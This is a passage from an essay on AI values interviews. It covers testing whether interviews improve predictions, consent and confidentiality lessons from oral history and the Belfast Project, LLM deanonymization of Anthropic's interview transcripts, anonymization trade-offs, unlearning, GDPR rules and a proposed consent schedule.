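With 20 decisions, the accuracy test is barely better than a coin toss. Two useful sessions in a row would both appear to have failed about 15% of the time. Two useless ones would both appear to have failed only about 38% of the time, so the developer would usually keep interviewing Joan needlessly. With 400 decisions, the figures are about 2% and 86%. But at 20 seconds each, 400 decisions would take Joan more than two hours, as long as the interview they are supposed to shorten. She would also get tired and answer less carefully.

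A developer with many users can pool their results to set a default number of sessions. If 100 people each make 20 decisions, the 2,000 predictions should show fairly clearly after which session accuracy stops rising for a typical user. To decide when to stop interviewing Joan, the developer can then rely mostly on whether she is still adding new concerns and limits, and use her own 20 decisions only to catch a large failure. People with unusual values may need more sessions than the default, and the developer can't identify them from the average.

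When the model's accuracy stops rising, the developer should check how high it got. Suppose the most common answer across all people matches Joan's 55% of the time, and Joan gives the same answer 80% of the time when asked again. A model that levels off at 75% has little room left to improve. If it levels off at 57%, it has learned almost nothing about her decisions from the sessions, as seems to have happened in Su and colleagues' one-hour interviews. In that case, more sessions of the same kind probably won't help, so the interviewer should change the questions.

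Joan's values may change after the interviews end. The developer could have her make a few of the old decisions again every six months, and resume the interviews if she changes many more answers than she did after two weeks. If her mother has a stroke in the meantime, the assistant should ask what Joan wants now without waiting for the next check.

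## What consent to a values interview must cover

After a few interviews, a developer may know that Joan dreads ending up like her grandmother, that she and her brother disagree about care homes, and how much risk she would accept on her mother's behalf. Joan shared this to get better advice, and she may not want the developer to train other people's assistants on her answers, show them to her employer, or use them to answer a hospital's questions for her. Oral historians have long faced a similar problem, because they record people's lives and then let strangers use the recordings.

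### Permission before and after recording

Oral historians ask for permission at least twice. Before recording, according to the Oral History Association's *OHA Statement on Ethics* (2018), the interviewer explains the project's goals and risks, warns that other people may later use the interview in any number of ways, and documents the narrator's agreement. Afterwards, the narrator signs a release that settles who may use the recording and how. The association's *Oral History Best Practices* (2018) recommends leaving the release until the interview is over, and notes that many oral historians prefer this because sensitive matters may come up during the interview. Someone who agrees to talk about their values may not foresee that they will end up describing a relative.

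The release may be a deed of gift, which transfers the recording, and sometimes the copyright, to an archive without payment. The Baylor University Institute for Oral History's *Oral History Deed-of-Gift Agreement* (2017) adds recordings and transcripts to the university's collections, which are available for research, nonprofit education and public use, including online.

Between the two agreements, the narrator reviews the transcript and can limit what she has agreed to. She can remove passages, and she may be able to close the interview until a certain date or decline to release it. According to *For Participants in Oral History Interviews* (2018), another of the association's guides, she can often withdraw even after signing. But once an interview is in an archive or in public use, it may be impossible to remove completely, so the historian should, when possible, tell her the date after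 which withdrawal becomes difficult or impossible. A developer could do much the same by telling Joan when training will start.

Oral historians are more likely than most social scientists to name the people they interview. A sociologist who interviews 40 caregivers usually promises them anonymity, and might quote one as "a daughter in her fifties," because the study is about caregivers in general. The Utah Historical Society's *Oral History Toolkit* (2024) recommends naming interviewees, because who they are shapes what they say, and treats anonymity as an exception to negotiate in advance. The Oral History Association's *Principles and Best Practices Glossary* counts information as anonymous only if nobody could work out whose it is, a standard that oral historians can rarely meet.

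Joan needs confidentiality, meaning that whoever holds the interview knows who she is and agrees not to tell others. She can't be anonymous to the assistant, because it has to link her values to her, but hardly anyone else needs to know whose they are.

### The Belfast Project

In 2001, Boston College began recording the memories of people who had fought in Northern Ireland's Troubles. Ed Moloney, a journalist, proposed and directed the project. Anthony McIntyre, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), interviewed 26 people from the republican side, and the collection also covered 14 members of Protestant paramilitary groups and one law enforcement officer. Because some participants might describe serious crimes, the project used codes instead of names, and only Moloney and the librarian could see the key. The organizers had planned to keep copies in Belfast too, but decided the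 recordings would be safe only in the United States.

Each interviewee signed an agreement that restricted access to their interview until their death unless they approved it earlier. The agreement read, "The ultimate power of release shall rest with me." But before the project started, the librarian, Robert O'Neill, had warned Moloney that he couldn't guarantee the college could refuse a court order. Moloney's own contract therefore required the college's promises to hold only "to the extent American law allows." The interviewees' agreements did not include those words, as Chief Judge Lynch (2012) pointed out in *In Re*.

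In 2010, Moloney published a book based on interviews with two men who had since died, one of them the former IRA member Brendan Hughes. News reports revealed that another former member, Dolours Price, had told researchers about her part in several killings. One victim was Jean McConville, a mother of ten and suspected informer who was murdered in 1972, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. British authorities investigating her death asked the United States for help under a treaty.

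The college received subpoenas for the Hughes and Price interviews in May 2011. It handed over Hughes's because his death had ended the restriction, but challenged the subpoena for Price's in court. In August a much broader subpoena demanded every interview with information about McConville's abduction and death. A federal judge refused to block either demand. He read the interviews in private and ordered the college to hand over Price's and 85 others.

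Moloney and McIntyre lost their own appeal in July 2012. The court relied on a 1972 Supreme Court decision about reporters to hold that promising confidentiality does not give researchers a right to withhold evidence from a criminal investigation. Judge Lynch called the situation "clearly avoidable," but added that the researchers would have had no constitutional case even if the interviewees had known the limits of the promise. Another judge, Juan Torruella, agreed reluctantly because he thought researchers deserved some protection. In April 2013, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

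The college had more success appealing the broader order. In May 2013, *In Re* (Torruella, 2013) cut the number of interviews the college had to hand over from 85 to 11 because the rest contained nothing relevant. The lower court had ordered the release of all 42 interviews in one person's series, though only two were relevant. By the time of the appeal ruling, the college had handed over the Price and Hughes material. Prosecutors later charged Ivor Bell, a veteran republican, based on recordings from the project, but a Belfast court cleared him in 2019 after the judge ruled the recordings inadmissible.

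Nobody can promise more confidentiality than the law allows. An agreement that stated this limit would have let people take it into account when deciding whether to talk, though it wouldn't have kept the recordings from the police. McIntyre swore that neither he nor his interviewees would have taken part if they had known about the limit. O'Neill also doubted that any paramilitary would have agreed without the assurances of confidentiality. Their accounts would then not have been recorded, but they were entitled to make that choice.

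Joan's interview could be used against her in court even if she confesses to no crime. Suppose her brother asks a court to make him their mother's guardian. His lawyer might demand the interview, in which Joan accepted some risk of injury for the sake of independence, and quote it as evidence of neglect.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

People may also agree to publication without expecting anyone to recognize them. Anthropic (2025) used its model Claude to interview 1,250 people (1,000 from the general workforce, 125 from creative professions and 125 from science) about their use of AI at work, for about 10 to 15 minutes each. It removed some identifying details and published the transcripts that December. According to Anthropic, all participants had consented to public release.

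Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, contacted the company a day after the release. She had examined 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work, and linked six of the interviews to specific publications (Li, 2026, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*). Some of these publications were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Being recognized could hurt participants, because some had criticized colleagues, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow.

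Li suggested that Anthropic take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again. The company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard." It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. A spokesperson told Northeastern Global News that the company follows rigorous procedures where people expect anonymity (*Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*).

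Participants had agreed to publication, but the interview script had also assured the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them. Many people would take that to mean nobody would find out who they were. A consent form should say separately whether the developer will publish a person's words, whether it will attach their name, and whether others might work out who they are anyway.

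Larger studies followed in 2026. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise and identified nine of 33 scientists. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined all 1,250 interviews. A first pass gave confident results for 124, but nearly half of these pointed only to the published dataset. After repeated checks, 43 matches remained (3.4% of the interviews), with a higher rate among scientists than in the other groups. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) also counted cases that pointed to a small group, such as a paper's coauthors, and found 53 (4.2%).

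Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches, so some may be wrong and the researchers may have missed other people. Wen and Li therefore wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people, whose identities they knew. The best systems identified 47% to 48% of these people. Many were journalists, filmmakers or company founders with a large public presence, so the rate for the general population would be far lower.

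In a values interview, which is longer and more intimate than a chat about work, the people most likely to identify the participant may be the ones she talks about. Joan has probably published nothing, and a stranger might never find her, but her brother would quickly recognize the story about the window.

### What anonymization protects and what it loses

The usual precaution is to remove names, dates and other explicit identifiers. Wen and Li tested this on 143 of their artificial interviews, all of which at least one AI system had identified in full. With the identifiers removed, at least one system still identified 85.3%. Replacing revealing details with plausible false ones worked better, reducing the systems' average success from 75.1% to 34.2%. But a transcript containing false facts is unsuitable for teaching an assistant Joan's values.

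Li and colleagues measured protection against identification and loss of usefulness on the 53 real interviews. They judged usefulness by how much a reader could still learn about the links between people's backgrounds and what they said. The ranges below cover three AI systems that tried to identify the interviewees.

| Method | Still identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
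| Remove explicit identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Ask a language model for a simple anonymous rewrite | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Rewrite repeatedly until a model can't infer eight personal attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the researchers' own method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Replace words at random, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

AURA finds the details that could identify each person and replaces only those passages with less specific ones. It did better than the older rewriting method on both privacy and usefulness, but it still lost about a quarter of the useful information, and the researchers don't guarantee that it will protect people against stronger systems in the future.

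For Joan, the lost quarter might include the details that matter most. "Her grandmother had to ask permission to open a window" could become "an older relative lost some control over daily life," which is much safer but could describe many families. Her exception would lose less, because "a move is right once someone no longer knows where she is at night" doesn't identify anyone. A developer who trains a shared model could use such rules and leave the stories out.

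### What else a transcript gives away

A model can infer things Joan never said. From her remarks about paid help and her brother, it might infer that she is short of money or expects to inherit the house. The researcher who earlier turned her story into training data also added a willingness to accept injury, which Joan hadn't mentioned. Agreeing to share her words doesn't mean agreeing to every conclusion someone draws from them. She should see the inferences a developer plans to store and be able to reject them, particularly since people may not notice how much they tell an AI interviewer over a long conversation.

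Joan's stories also contain information about people who haven't consented. Her uncle might object to being described as controlling, and her mother's fall is medical information. In its glossary, the Oral History Association advises historians to consider such third parties when they give access to an interview. A developer can replace names with descriptions such as "an uncle" and drop medical details that the assistant doesn't need. The developer has to keep the fall, because Joan wants advice about it, but can exclude it from shared training data. If her mother is able to decide, Joan could ask for her consent.

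Later uses are harder to explain in advance. Many people whose interviews are in oral history archives signed their releases before language models existed, and historians are now arguing about what those releases should permit. The Oral History Association's *Author Interview* (2026) describes a special section on AI in its journal, in which the archivist Douglas Boyd asks whether AI could make access to old interviews more ethical. The association's core principles allow people to renegotiate terms as a project proceeds. If a developer wants to use Joan's interview for a new purpose, or sells its business to an insurer, it should ask for her consent again and treat silence as a refusal.

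An employer that pays for the assistant and controls the account could get access to the interview without a court order. Joan, for example, might have told the interviewer that she would cut her hours if her mother got worse. Asking her to consent to her employer's access wouldn't help much, because she may not feel free to refuse her boss. The developer should give the employer no access to the interview.

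It is harder to keep interview records from courts, which can also override a promise to delete them. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. The best protection is for the developer not to have the records. It can delete the audio after transcription and the transcript once Joan has approved her profile, or store everything on her own device. But several checks on a profile require going back to her exact words, which early deletion prevents. Joan should hear about both the benefit and the drawback of early deletion before she decides.

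### Withdrawal and European law

How much of her data Joan can withdraw depends on where the developer has put it. If the assistant reads her transcript or value profile from a file each time she makes a request, the developer can delete the file and the assistant will stop using it. The same goes for a reward model or adapter trained only on her data.

Joan's influence is harder to remove from a model trained on many people's interviews, because each transcript has slightly changed the same set of numbers. The surest way is to return to the model from before that training and repeat the training without her interview. Faster methods are meant to make the finished model behave as if it had never been trained on her data, but they usually come without proof that no trace remains. With any of these methods, the developer also has to find the material it derived from her interview, including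 the invented requests about the stove and the care home. Those requests contain none of Joan's sentences, but they were created to teach a model her values.

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper form of retraining in 2021. The developer divides people into groups, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' answers, so that a withdrawal affects only one group. With 20 equal groups and ten withdrawals a month, the expected number of groups to retrain is

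20 × (1 − (19/20)¹⁰) ≈ 8

That saves more than half the work, although models trained on smaller groups may be less accurate. The developer could also retrain on a published schedule and tell Joan how long her influence might last.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of data that reveal someone's political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or health, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A developer should assume that the ban covers a values interview, because McAdams's script includes direct questions about religion and politics, though a preference for independence may not count as a philosophical belief. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the ban can also cover data that reveal such matters only indirectly, so it may apply to inferences drawn from the interview.

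Joan can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. She can then have her data erased if the developer has no other legal basis for keeping it, with exceptions for legal claims and some archives and research. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, and the GDPR doesn't say whether a developer must retrain a model that learned from her while her consent was valid. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge whether it is case by case. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order its deletion. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to relax some of the GDPR's rules for AI, so a developer needs to check the current text.

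### Clicks and stored chats

None of this makes interviews worse for privacy than the alternatives. Joan's choice of the reply about grab rails reveals very little, much less than her story about the window. But hundreds of choices between replies on care, religion and money can reveal a lot, and she may see them as feedback on the product rather than information about herself.

Consent is harder to get for chat memory than for an interview. At the start of an interview, someone can ask Joan for permission, and she knows that its purpose is to learn about her. But when she told the chatbot that her mother had fallen, she wanted help that evening. The Google DeepMind trial suggested that people may also tell a chatbot with memory more than they realize.

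A developer that keeps years of Joan's chats learns more about her from them than from an interview, so it should apply the same permissions to both. It should also tell her when it saves something from a chat. Asking "I'll remember that your mother lives alone. Is that all right?" after every message would be annoying, but it is reasonable for information about health, beliefs and other people's affairs.

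### A consent schedule for Joan

The GDPR's preamble says that people should be able to consent separately to different kinds of processing where that is appropriate. For a values interview, the developer could ask for five permissions:

| Permission | What Joan agrees to | What happens if she withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | One session on stated topics, with a date for deleting the audio | The interviewer stops, and the developer deletes the recording |
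| Summarizing | A value profile, including inferences, that she has read and corrected | The developer deletes the profile, and the assistant stops using it |
| Training | A model for her alone or one shared with other users, as separate choices | The developer deletes her own model. It leaves her out of the next shared one, but the current one may keep traces until a stated date |
| Sharing | Named passages for a named person and purpose | The developer ends access and asks for deletion, but can't recall copies |
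| Acting for her | A list of actions, with limits on spending and on whom the assistant may contact | The assistant stops at once, but may be unable to undo what it has done |

The developer should ask Joan for permission to record before the session, and tell her then that a court could demand the material. The other consent questions can wait until she has read the transcript, preferably a few days later, when she is no longer caught up in the conversation. The default answer to each of these should be "no". Joan should still get the assistant's advice if she refuses to let the developer use the material to train a shared model, because otherwise her consent to training would hardly be voluntary.

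Joan might allow the recording, the profile and a model of her own, but refuse the shared model. She might let the assistant send her brother the passage about the last winter, which she has never managed to explain to him herself, but not the passage about their uncle. She might also let the assistant book a plumber for up to $300. The assistant would need separate permission to answer the hospital's questions about her mother, and Joan may have no legal right to give it.

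The schedule also has to cover what happens when Joan can no longer change her answers. Hughes's agreement let the librarian release his interviews once he died, and the police had them within a few years. Joan could have her interviews deleted or leave them to someone she trusts. She should also decide what happens if she develops dementia, because the assistant might keep acting on permissions she no longer remembers giving.
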